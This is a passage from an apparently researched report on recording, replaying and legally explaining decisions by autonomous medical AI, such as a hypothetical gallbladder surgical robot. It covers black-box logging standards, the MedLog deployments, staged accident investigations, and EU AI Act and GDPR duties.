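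| Level | What the robot must have |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | A timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log |

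A manufacturer's claim to comply with the standard would mean little by itself, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, and level 1 for users requires only a manual. Winfield, Booth and colleagues say such a claim would be misleading and that manufacturers should state the system's level for each group.

They also discuss a fictional robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. They consider level 3 sufficient for investigators, because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and does not learn. By that reasoning, a surgical robot built on neural networks should reach levels 4 and 5.

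But level 4 is difficult for such a robot. A planner that follows written rules can log the rule it applied. A neural network has no such rule, so the manufacturer might fill the field for reasons with the output of a post hoc method, which could be false. Some members of the group drafting the standard were similarly concerned that a system's own interpretation of events could introduce errors into the record. It would be safer to log the network's inputs and scores and leave the field for reasons empty. The robot would then not meet level 4, but investigators would not waste time on an invented reason.

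### What the gallbladder robot should record

For the bile duct case, a recorder would need at least the following.

| What to record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Camera images exactly as the networks received them | Whether glare, blood or a dirty lens obscured the ducts |
| Instrument positions and forces | Whether the robot had pulled the common bile duct out of place minutes earlier |
| Software version, parameters and thresholds | Which networks made the decision, and whether the threshold was really 0.70 |
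| The network's output and its confidence | That it labelled the duct "cystic duct" with a score of 0.72 |
| Rejected alternatives | That "common bile duct" scored 0.25 |
| Alerts and everything else on the monitor | That the surgeon could see the label but not the score |
| The surgeon's inputs | Whether the surgeon tried to stop the robot, and when |

All of these need to share one clock, or investigators might not be able to tell whether the surgeon pressed the stop button before or after the clip closed. Even in the draft standard's own example, the "Run" command has the same time as a "Halt" command eight records earlier, probably because of a typing error.

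Rejected alternatives are the hardest item to supply. The labelling network scores every label, so the recorder can save them all, but a policy that turns an image directly into a movement may never compare that movement with any other. In that case, there are no alternatives to save unless the engineers redesign the policy.

### Recorders that film the team

The robot's recorder could not show whether the surgeon was looking at the monitor when the label appeared, so investigators would also need a recording of the room. Some hospitals already make such recordings with a product called the OR Black Box, which uses cameras, microphones and other sensors in the operating theatre, along with video from inside the patient. Software and human analysts then review the recordings for errors and distractions. The product would have filmed the surgeon but not stored the robot's scores, so it complements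 an ethical black box and cannot replace one.

Its purpose is also different. *Machine MD* (Davidson, Nunnelley and colleagues, 2023) reports on a Canadian workshop where one of the system's developers said it is for improving quality, not apportioning liability. Software blurs faces, bodies, shoes and anything that might identify the room, and human analysts blur whatever it misses.

Participants at the workshop still worried about surveillance. Investigators generally consult an aircraft's recordings only after an incident, whereas the OR Black Box feeds recordings of every operation into a hospital's quality reviews. Staff might reasonably fear that a manager would use the recordings to decide whether to renew their contracts. Blurring the video reduces the risk to patients, but someone with a very rare disease may still be identifiable. Hospitals that use the system let patients opt out,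 and the participants disagreed about whether that is enough.

Clinicians' fear of blame can also keep the recordings from patients. Most US states require hospitals to review their own care, and generally protect the resulting records from use in lawsuits. In some states the protection covers only records made for the review, so an injured patient could argue that the raw video belongs in their medical record. In others it also covers records that prompted the review, which makes that argument harder. The legal scholar Nathan Cortez told the workshop that the few court decisions so far seem to depend on why the hospital made the video.

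Staff may refuse to work under cameras if the recordings can be used against them, but patients may lose their best evidence if the recordings can't be used. This conflict is mostly about filming people, since the gallbladder robot's scores, software version and instrument positions reveal very little about the staff. A hospital could give the patient the robot's log and keep the film of the team under stricter protection. The log of the surgeon's inputs reveals more about staff than the robot's log but less than the film, and it could help a surgeon show that they pressed the stop button in time.

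### Who can obtain the robot's data

According to *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, remote-controlled surgical robots can already record the surgeon's hand movements and the resulting paths of the instruments, known as *telemetry*, as well as the video the surgeon sees. In a lawsuit, these records could help to establish whether the surgeon or the manufacturer is the right defendant. Telemetry covers most of what matters for these robots because the surgeon makes the decisions. If an autonomous robot moved its arm to the wrong duct, however, telemetry would show the movement but not the reason for it.

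It is much less clear who can obtain the telemetry after an injury. *Counsel* describes its value to litigators but not how a patient would get it. A court can usually order a defendant to disclose relevant data, but the patient must know the data exists and may have to start a legal claim first. Before that, access probably depends on whether the hospital or the manufacturer holds the data and what their contract says about it.

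The Therac-25 shows the danger of leaving this to the manufacturer. After the first overdose in Tyler, Hager asked AECL about other accidents and, by his account, its staff said they knew of none. Leveson and Turner find this odd, because the company must at least have known about an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. A month before the Tyler overdose, AECL had also told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's striped burn. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown, and its staff reconsidered only after a second overdose there a year later.

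According to Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021), Gregory Falco and colleagues want recorders in all kinds of autonomous systems, including medical devices that use AI, and think companies should have to publish the data so that independent analysts can study it. They do not call for government mandates, and expect insurers, courts and customers to put pressure on companies instead. That pressure may lead companies to install recorders, since insurers want to know what they are insuring, but it seems less likely to make companies publish evidence against themselves. Publishing the full record of an operation would also violate the patient's privacy. It would be more practical for the hospital to receive its own copy automatically after every operation and give the patient access to the parts that concern them.

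### MedLog, a log for clinical software

A program that renews prescriptions has no arms or cameras, so its recorder can be an ordinary log. Computers have long used a protocol called syslog to record events in a common format, but medical AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called MedLog, which creates a record every time a model runs. A 2026 revision of the paper reports on four deployments.

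Each record has nine fields. The examples in the table come from the earlier invented case, in which one agent's summary left out the patient's rash and a second agent then prescribed penicillin. They are from the second agent's record.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Times, protocol version and identifiers | Event 2, which followed event 1 |
| Model | The model and its exact version | The prescribing model |
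| User | The person or program that ran the model | The history-taking agent, on behalf of the patient |
| Target | Whom or what the output concerns | The patient |
| Inputs | What the model received | "No serious allergies" |
| Internal artifacts | Reasoning text, retrieved documents, confidence scores | The guideline the agent looked up |
| Outputs | What the model gave to patients or clinicians | A prescription for penicillin |
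| Outcomes | What happened next, if anyone knows | An allergic reaction |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | A complaint from the pharmacist |

The software builds each record in stages. It sends the first five fields when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model crashes. It adds the others as they become available, which for an outcome could be weeks later. All messages go through a channel that only accepts new data, which gives some protection against tampering.

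MedLog gives every event its own identifier. To link an agent's steps, an event can also carry the identifiers of the whole run and of the event that led to it. With these, an investigator could trace the prescription back to event 1 and see that the rash was in its inputs but missing from its outputs. But the linking identifiers are optional, and if a company leaves them out, the investigator gets separate events and has to guess their order from the times. The linking identifiers should be compulsory for any agent that acts without approval.

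The field for internal artifacts is also optional. It can hold a language model's chain of thought, though the logged text may not accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

### Four deployments

| Place | What the model did | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warned of severe tetanus, using a sensor worn by the patient | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions about sepsis care for a quality report | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
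| Bern | Warned of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| New York | Predicted which patients would miss appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The number of records depends mostly on how often each model ran and what the hospital chose to log. In Bern, the warning system BEACON updated its predictions every five minutes, producing over 1,000 records per patient, and the log exposed a flaw in its alarms. The tetanus system created a record only when its estimated probability of severe disease passed 50%. Its log is therefore of little use for finding patients who deteriorated without a warning, which is the failure a hospital would most want to find.

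Noori and colleagues have shown that hospitals can log models on a large scale and learn from the results. They have not yet tested MedLog on an autonomous clinical system. The models in Bern and Ho Chi Minh City only gave warnings, and the other two did administrative work. MedLog would also be awkward to use for a surgical robot. If a robot made ten decisions a second and logged each one, it would generate as many records in about eight 45-minute operations as the Bern hospital did in 114 days. A better design would give the robot its own recorder and have MedLog hold one entry that points to the file.

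Logs of this kind need not cost much. Engineers can add MedLog at the point where a hospital's systems send requests to a model, without changing the model. The tetanus model ran on an ordinary laptop. Where the internet connection is unreliable, a device can store records and send them later, and a clinic with few resources can start by recording only the header, model and outputs. Staff time is probably the larger expense, because somebody has to review the records and decide what to do about them.

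Adding the log this way also weakens manufacturers' control. A hospital can keep its own copy of what it sent to a company's model and what the model returned, even if the company refuses to disclose anything about the model. A surgical robot's networks exchange data inside the machine, so the hospital has to rely on a contract or the law to get a copy.

Privacy is a harder problem. MedLog's records can contain patients' identities, clinical details and traces of what clinicians did. To limit this exposure, a hospital can store references to the data instead of the data itself, as the team in Bern did. But if a laboratory corrects a result after the model has used it and the database doesn't keep the old value, the reference may lead an investigator to a number the model never received. Detailed logs could also help an attacker copy a model or work out whose data its developers used for training.

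Clinicians may fear software logs as much as cameras. The tetanus system labelled each alert "handled" or "ignored" depending on whether a clinician interacted with it. It labelled alerts "ignored" more often for patients with the most severe disease. Noori and colleagues suggest that these alerts may have seemed redundant because the deterioration was already obvious, although the clinicians may also have been tired of alerts. In a lawsuit, "ignored" could easily sound like negligence. A neutral label such as "no response recorded" would be fairer and more accurate.

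### What to keep, and for how long

Noori and colleagues suggest that hospitals could keep full records during trials and after major updates, and then record only a random sample of cases or those that a rule marks as risky. They could also keep summaries for a long time and delete the details sooner.

Sampling works well for measuring how often a model makes mistakes but badly for explaining a particular injury. If a hospital kept detailed records of a random 5% of operations, there would be a 95% chance that it had no such record of the operation a patient asked about. Selecting risky operations would help only if the system could identify them. The gallbladder robot was set to stop if its score fell below a threshold, but its score for the wrong duct was above it, so a selection rule based on that threshold would have treated the operation as routine.

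Overwriting is just as risky, because a recorder with a small memory could lose the evidence before anyone knew there was an injury to investigate. The bile duct patient turned yellow two days after the operation, and by then the robot might have operated on a dozen other people. After the first overdose in Tyler, the staff treated patients with the Therac-25 for the rest of the day.

A hospital should therefore copy the complete record after every operation and keep it until complications have had time to appear, which for some bile duct injuries takes months. The storage is affordable. If a robot analyses ten high-definition images a second, saving every image exactly as the network received it takes about 170 gigabytes for a 45-minute operation, before compression. At 500 operations a year, that is about 84 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives that cost very little compared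 with a surgical robot.

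## Reconstructing a decision from its record

With a good recorder, investigators of the bile duct injury could learn within an hour that the labelling network had mislabelled the common bile duct as the cystic duct, with a score of 0.72, and that the robot had then clipped it. They would have to run the network again and experiment on it to learn why it produced that label.

### From the record to a reason

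Reconstruction starts with putting every record on one timeline. The robot, the anaesthetic machine and the room camera may each have their own clock. Even the robot's and its recorder's times can differ, so the draft standard from Winfield and colleagues stores both.

A difference of a few seconds between two clocks can make a surgeon's accurate account look false. Suppose the surgeon says that an anaesthetic alarm went off just after the label appeared. By the robot's clock, the label appeared at 10:42:14 and the clip closed at 10:42:18. The anaesthetic machine logged its alarm at 10:42:20, two seconds after the clip closed, so the surgeon seems to have invented an excuse. But the video of the room shows the label appearing on the monitor and picks up the sound of the alarm one second later. The surgeon was right, and the anaesthetic machine's clock was five seconds ahead of the robot's.

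Engineers then restore the software exactly as it was during the operation, including the parameters, the 0.70 threshold and the code that resizes each image. They also need the images as the network received them, because a compressed copy may lack details that affected the score.

To replay the decision, the engineers run the restored network on the recorded images. If the scores match the original 0.72 and 0.25, they have probably restored everything that matters. If the top score is 0.58, they may have the wrong version of the network, or a hardware fault may have affected the original result. A successful replay doesn't explain the mistake, but it reproduces it so that the engineers can experiment on it.

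They can now change one input at a time. The results in this table are invented.

| Change to the image | Score for "cystic duct" | Score for "common bile duct" | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.25 | Clip the duct |
| Remove the glare | 0.73 | 0.24 | Clip the duct |
| Widen the duct by 1 mm | 0.71 | 0.26 | Clip the duct |
| Remove the redness and swelling | 0.61 | 0.36 | Stop and call the surgeon |
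| Move the duct back to its normal position | 0.22 | 0.75 | Leave the duct alone |

In this example, the network relied mostly on the duct's position and partly on the look of the tissue. Width hardly mattered.

Edited images can mislead, because the network may react to traces of the edit that are unlike anything in its training data. Real images are a useful check. The robot pulled the gallbladder upwards four minutes before the clip, so the recording also shows the duct in its normal place. If the network labelled the duct correctly in those images, position becomes a more convincing explanation. The engineers should also try some changes in pairs, in case either of two causes was enough on its own.

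So far, all the evidence comes from one patient. The manufacturer can check for a general weakness by running the network on recordings of earlier operations. If the network mislabels the duct in 12 of 80 recordings with a similar pull but only 2 of 800 without one, the hospital can explain to the patient that the robot moved the duct and then failed to recognise it.

The last step is to compare the robot with a competent surgeon, because surgeons sometimes clip the wrong duct too. They are taught to clip neither the cystic duct nor the artery until they have cleared away enough tissue to see that these are the only two structures running into the gallbladder. If the video shows that the robot clipped without this view, it fell below the ordinary standard, whatever its scores were. An investigator could find this out from the video alone, so it may be sensible to check it first.

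### Knowing how it ended

Everyone who reviews the bile duct case knows that the patient turned yellow, which makes the mistake look more obvious than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. In cases where the real injury had been temporary, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was described as permanent.

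Replay can make hindsight bias worse. Investigators can freeze the image and study it for ten minutes with the right duct outlined, whereas the surgeon had four seconds and a label without a score. They also know which of the robot's thousands of movements to look at. The pull seems reckless once they know what followed, but the robot may have pulled just as hard in hundreds of operations that went well.

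To reduce the bias, the hospital could show several surgeons the recording at normal speed, stop it before the robot places the clip, and ask what they would do next. It should mix in recordings of uneventful operations so that the surgeons do not expect a disaster. If eight out of ten would have clipped the same duct, it would be hard to call the robot's choice incompetent. To judge the supervising surgeon fairly, reviewers should see only what was on the monitor at the time.

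Engineers who try enough changes to an image will eventually find one that reverses the system's label, and they may mistake that change for the cause. They should write down which changes they plan to test before they start, and report the ones that made no difference.

### Where replay fails

Replay works best on a locked model that always gives the same output for the same input, which many language models don't do. Noori and colleagues logged the answers of a language model in San Diego that was asked the same questions about each patient several times. On average, pairs of its answers agreed 95.4% of the time, but agreement fell to 86.4% when the model had to identify infections from doctors' notes.

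When a model can give different answers to the same input, an investigator who replays a decision only once can easily draw the wrong conclusion. To test whether a change to the input matters, it is better to run the original and altered inputs many times each and compare the results. Suppose the model gives its original answer in 86 of 100 runs with the original input and in 80 of 100 with the altered one. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the change may have had no effect. Saving the number that starts the model's random number generator can sometimes make an exact replay possible.

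An investigator can use a recorded version number to rerun a decision only if someone has kept that version of the model. A company that runs a prescribing model on its own servers might retire it before an injured patient complains, leaving the hospital with a complete log of inputs but no model to run them through. If the model keeps learning, the investigator needs a copy from the moment of the decision. MedLog's optional field for internal artifacts can hold that copy.

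Some policies also carry information forward from earlier images, so the last image is not enough to reproduce a decision. If the recorder did not save this internal memory, engineers have to replay the operation from the beginning, which might be impossible if some of the video is missing.

The most serious limit is that the patient's body responds to what the machine does. Engineers can safely change the label on a recorded image, because everything that happened before it stays the same. But if the robot had pulled less hard, the tissue would have moved differently, the camera would have captured different images, and the robot would have responded to those in about 2,400 further decisions. A simulator could supply the images that were never recorded, but the answer would then depend on how well it imitates inflamed tissue.

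Restaging the event with a real robot would not solve this either. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues expect a robot's data to differ even between two scenarios designed to be identical, because the robot and the people around it keep responding to one another.

Replaying a surgical robot's record can show that the network would have labelled the duct correctly in its normal position, but not that the patient would have gone home well. If the robot had stopped and called the surgeon, the surgeon might have clipped the same duct. Similarly, engineers may be able to prove that a correct glucose reading would have halved an insulin pump's dose, but a doctor has to judge whether half the dose would have kept the patient conscious.

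### The alarm that faded as its data aged

Some faults are almost impossible to find by reconstructing a single decision, because each record looks normal. BEACON, the intensive-care warning system that Noori and colleagues logged in Bern, had a fault like this. Its inputs include blood lactate tests.

The researchers looked at records from the eight hours before patients' circulation failed. BEACON's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor who saw the risk fall would probably have been reassured, even though the model was using out-of-date results.

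Noori and colleagues infer that BEACON partly treats a recent test as a sign that the doctors are worried. Its developers had foreseen this and checked for it by simulating measurements at regular intervals, and they found only a minor effect. But they had classed times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing as "ambiguous" and left them out of training and testing. Those are the times when results become outdated, so the check excluded most of the cases that could have revealed the fault.

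The log is strong evidence that the warnings were unreliable for patients with old results, but weaker evidence of why. The averages compare different patients at different times, and doctors presumably order fewer tests for people who look stable. Some of these patients may have had good readings on everything else until shortly before they deteriorated, in which case a low score was partly reasonable. To separate the two explanations, engineers could replay a record with a fresh lactate result through BEACON, changing only the age of the result to 22 hours.

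Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms for circulatory failure, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, but Noori and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. Replay cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, the hospital would have to withhold some alarms at random, which would be hard to justify if the alarms might be saving lives.

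If the alarms do prompt tests, the two findings together are worrying. A patient with old results gets a low predicted risk, so there is no alarm, and the doctors are less likely to order the test that would correct the prediction.

The log also confirmed a staff complaint about frequent alarms just after patients arrived. The first hour accounted for 16.5% of all alarms, and these were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending first-hour alarms to physicians. Anyone investigating a later death in Bern needs to know about that change, because an alarm in the log may never have reached a doctor.

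### Explanations generated from a log

Few patients could read a robot's log, and many doctors would struggle to. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions about a log in ordinary language. A recorder stores the robot's position, speed, planned route and other data. It protects some of the messages with linked cryptographic codes stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly rewrite. When somebody asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in a tidied version of the log, and a language model uses them to write an answer.

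The researchers tested the system on a robot that had to visit three places in a simulated hospital. They ran three versions of the test, and in the hardest, an obstacle blocked the only door to the first place, so the robot cancelled that goal. They asked the system 16 questions six times in each version, and GPT-4, a stronger language model, compared the 288 answers with reference answers.

The system usually explained correctly why the robot had changed its route. It was less reliable when the robot had cancelled a goal, the sort of failure an investigator would be most likely to ask about, and it sometimes failed to report that a journey had ended in cancellation. In that version, fewer than 65% of its answers to a general question about what had happened were correct until the researchers added more detailed instructions to the question.

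Seventeen people also rated the explanations, and most of the ratings were high. They disagreed about answers that were factually wrong, so some of them apparently still found those answers useful. The sample is small and the language model, Llama 2, is old. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but readers might find the remaining ones even harder to spot.

The blockchain can prove that nobody has altered the protected data, but the language model can still misread them. The protection was also incomplete. When the recorder calculated a code for one message in ten, it could lose more than 30% of the messages on its fastest channels. When it calculated a code for one in a hundred, it lost less than 5%, but someone could then alter the other 99 without changing any code.

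A fluent account can easily go beyond the record. For the bile duct case, a language model might write that the robot mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct because inflammation had made it look narrow. The record supports the claim that the robot confused the ducts, but not the claim about inflammation, which the invented tests above would contradict. Human investigators write sentences like this too, especially when under pressure to give a family an answer. A simple safeguard is to cite the log entry, test or interview that supports each sentence in a report, and to label any sentence without such support as a guess.

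### Logging the reason with the decision

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, instead has the robot record its reasons as it makes each decision. The design, called TRACE, divides the robot's software into four layers, each of which adds to the record. The examples in the table apply TRACE to the gallbladder robot.

| Layer | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Each object and the sensor data behind it | The duct's label and scores, and the part of the image they came from |
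| Belief | What the robot infers from those objects | Nothing is blocking the clip applier |
| Action | The chosen action, the alternatives, the reason and what would have changed the choice | Clip the duct, but stop if the score is below 0.70 |
| Verification | Whether the robot did what it intended | The clip closed in the planned place |

Temel tested TRACE on a simulated warehouse robot that made 500 decisions in five situations, and scored the records on three measures. *Evidence traceability*, the share of decision factors that the log links to sensor data, was 98.6%. *Temporal continuity*, the share of the period that the records cover, was 99.0%. *Decision reconstructability*, the share of decisions for which the log contains the action, the alternatives and a reason, was 98.1%.

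The last figure, 98.1%, means little because it largely reflects the simulation's settings. Temel programmed the simulation to cut off the reason in 2% of decisions and to run out of time before recording what would have changed the choice in 2.5%, and attributes the shortfall to these two failures. Temel also reports that 23 of the 500 records were not fully reconstructable, which would make the score 95.4%. The 98.1% is the average of the scores for the five situations, and the paper does not explain the difference.

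The comparison with other methods is weaker still. Temel gives SHAP an evidence traceability of 30% to 35%, and two other methods even less, but estimated these figures from how the methods work, without running them. SHAP was not designed to keep a log, so a low score for logging is expected.

The main problem with decision reconstructability is that it measures whether the log contains a reason, not whether the reason is true. A robot that logged "obstacle detected" for every decision, along with an action and some alternatives, would score 100%. The gallbladder robot would also score 100% for the entry "cystic duct identified, score 0.72", even though it had found a different duct and the entry doesn't show why the network classified it as the cystic duct.

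TRACE's records could still be a useful starting point for replay. In one simulated case, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, and its log recorded that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least two metres away. An engineer can test that claim by changing the distance and running the decision again. To evaluate the whole design more fairly, researchers could plant known faults in a robot, give the records to independent investigators and count how often they find the right cause.

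### What witnesses add

The British research project RoboTIPS has come closest to an evaluation of that kind. Its researchers staged accidents involving robots with ethical black boxes, then asked investigators who did not know what had happened to work it out.

In 2022 the RoboTIPS researchers staged an accident with a care robot, first as a pilot and then in full. A neighbour found an elderly person injured on the kitchen floor while the robot, which should have called for help, wandered about. The investigators examined the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's data. Winfield writes on his blog that the testimony in the pilot was "not always reliable", but the investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident both times. A 2023 case involved a girl who had become attached to a toy robot dog. The researchers staged only the investigation, partly because staging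 a child's distress would have been unethical. According to the project's own notes (RoboTIPS, 2025), the investigators found out why the dog had misbehaved, and the scenario's causes included a software virus.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, gives the most detailed account. In February 2024, a volunteer playing a warehouse worker called Paul wore a powered frame that helps people lift things. In the scenario, Paul scuffles with his supervisor Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps working alone until a box falls on his face and knocks him out.

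The witnesses soon made it clear that there had been two accidents, not one. They also told the investigators about the argument, the manager's advice and the missing supervisor, none of which was in the data. The data also helped the investigators correct a witness. In the scenario, the manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement, while Paul insists that the frame stopped responding. The recorder's readings all dropped to zero at the time of the second accident because the frame had lost power, which supported Paul's account.

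The investigators could not be sure whether Mike had been pushed or had tripped during the scuffle. Mike said that Paul had used the frame to push him, and Paul denied it. The recorder showed no arm movement at the time, but a fault had prevented it from saving data from the sensors on Paul's muscles.

The zeros were also hard to interpret, because a broken recorder could have produced them just as easily as a power failure. Winfield and colleagues suggest adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. A surgical robot should have one too. Without it, a gap in the log just before a clip closes could mean that the robot had failed, the recorder had failed, or somebody had deleted the entries.

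These exercises were much easier than the bile duct case would be. The investigators had to find out that a machine had lost power or misbehaved, and none of the published accounts describes them replaying a neural network's decision. The researchers had also designed the recorder and the accidents. Even so, the two people who investigated the exoskeleton accident found its data hard to interpret without an expert on exoskeletons. A hospital would need someone who understood the robot and, preferably, did not work for its manufacturer.

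The exoskeleton investigators also regretted interviewing the witnesses before reading the log, because the data would have helped them ask better questions. But an investigator who has already read the log may steer a witness towards what it contains. After a bile duct injury, it would be safer to interview the surgeon twice. The surgeon would first describe the operation from memory, as soon as possible after doctors find the injury. The investigators would then read the log and return with specific questions, such as whether the surgeon noticed the robot pulling the gallbladder upwards four minutes before the clip.

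## What law requires to be explained and recorded

The exoskeleton investigators had data because the researchers had fitted a recorder. After an injury in a real hospital, the law partly determines whether a record exists and whether the patient can see it.

Three legal duties are easy to confuse. A duty to record requires keeping data about what a system did. A duty to inform requires describing how the system works in general, usually before anyone uses it. A duty to explain requires telling a particular person why the system made a decision about them. The European Union has written detailed duties to record and inform for surgical robots, though most do not apply until 2028. Its AI law does not give patients a right to an explanation if one of these robots clips their bile duct.

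### The EU's AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Lawyers had doubted whether devices already covered by medical device law also fell under these rules, but according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a political agreement in May 2026 settled the matter. The gallbladder robot would almost certainly qualify as high-risk.

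The Act calls the company that develops and sells a system its *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. In the bile duct case these are the manufacturer and the hospital.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Manufacturer | A system that can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 13 | Manufacturer | Instructions on the system's accuracy, its known risks, and how to interpret its output and collect its logs |
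| 14 | Manufacturer | A design that lets a supervisor understand the output, notice problems and stop the system |
| 19 | Manufacturer | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Hospital | Following the instructions, assigning competent supervisors, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployers of certain other high-risk systems | Explaining the system's role in a decision to the person affected |

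Article 12 of the EU AI Act is vague about what to log. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and the logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match and who checked the result.

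The maker of a surgical robot has no such list. It could log the time and position of every clip, leave out the camera images and scores, and claim to comply. That claim ought to fail, because nobody could tell from such a log that the network confuses ducts, but a regulator or court would have to decide.

A technical standard could settle the question in advance. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, became a draft international standard in 2025. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer that follows a standard is presumed to comply only if the standard becomes a European one and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, so final publication alone would not be enough. Until then, a hospital can write the standard's requirements into its purchase contract.

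The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, because some bile duct injuries take months to appear and patients usually have years to sue. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, and national rules on medical records may require a longer one. But a hospital that keeps logs for six months by default could delete the evidence before the patient has found a lawyer.

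Article 14 may be the most useful to the supervising surgeon. It requires a way to stop the machine and a design that helps supervisors interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The gallbladder robot had a stop button, but its monitor displayed the label "cystic duct" without the score of 0.72. A surgeon could argue that nobody can interpret a label properly without knowing how close the system came to choosing the alternative.

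Article 86 contains the Act's only right to an explanation of an individual decision, and it does not cover the robot. It applies to systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, whereas medical devices such as the robot are high-risk under Annex I. Annex III does include software that sorts emergency patients by urgency and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. A patient could therefore demand an explanation from the hospital if a triage program sent them to the back of the queue, but not if a robot clipped their duct. This difference is hard to defend in principle, since the robot's patient may be worse off and the robot had more autonomy.

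Even where Article 86 applies, the hospital has to explain only the AI's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". It might do this by saying that the program gave the patient a low priority because of normal blood pressure and no chest pain. It would not have to find out why the network weighed those facts as it did.

### Later dates and possible exemptions

These duties were originally going to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 August 2028, and moved the date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They did not postpone Article 86, but they did postpone the rules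 that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Robots already on sale may be exempt for much longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2031 that the Act does not require to log anything. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to delay redesigning a faulty network, because the redesign could bring the whole system under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on the country.

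In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, Parliament and the member states rejected the proposal in May 2026, and the Omnibus moved only machinery.

However, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because a sector's own law already gives equivalent protection. These include the articles on logging, instructions, oversight and the manufacturer's retention of logs. Article 26 is not included, so the hospital would still have to keep its logs, but that would achieve little if the manufacturer no longer had to produce any. The EU's medical device law has no general logging rule like Article 12, so it should be difficult to argue that its protection is equivalent.

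The medical device law is under revision. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee wants to remove requirements that duplicate the AI Act and have the Commission write rules specifically for AI devices. It also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote in mid-December and must then negotiate with the member states, so the duties that eventually apply to the gallbladder robot could differ from those in the table.

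### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients something close to a right to an explanation. Anyone subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If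 the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, so a manufacturer could still choose the counterfactual that draws least attention to its own decisions. The ruling also requires the explanation to reflect the procedure actually applied, which gives some protection against this if a regulator checks that it does.

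It is unclear whether the ruling covers a surgical robot. The robot's choice of duct had a significant effect on the patient, but a hospital could argue that the decision was not solely automated because a surgeon was watching. The patient could answer that a surgeon with four seconds to press a stop button made no real decision. The ruling much more clearly covers a program that refuses to renew a prescription with no clinician involved. If the rule does apply, the GDPR also generally requires the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, because the decision is based on health data.

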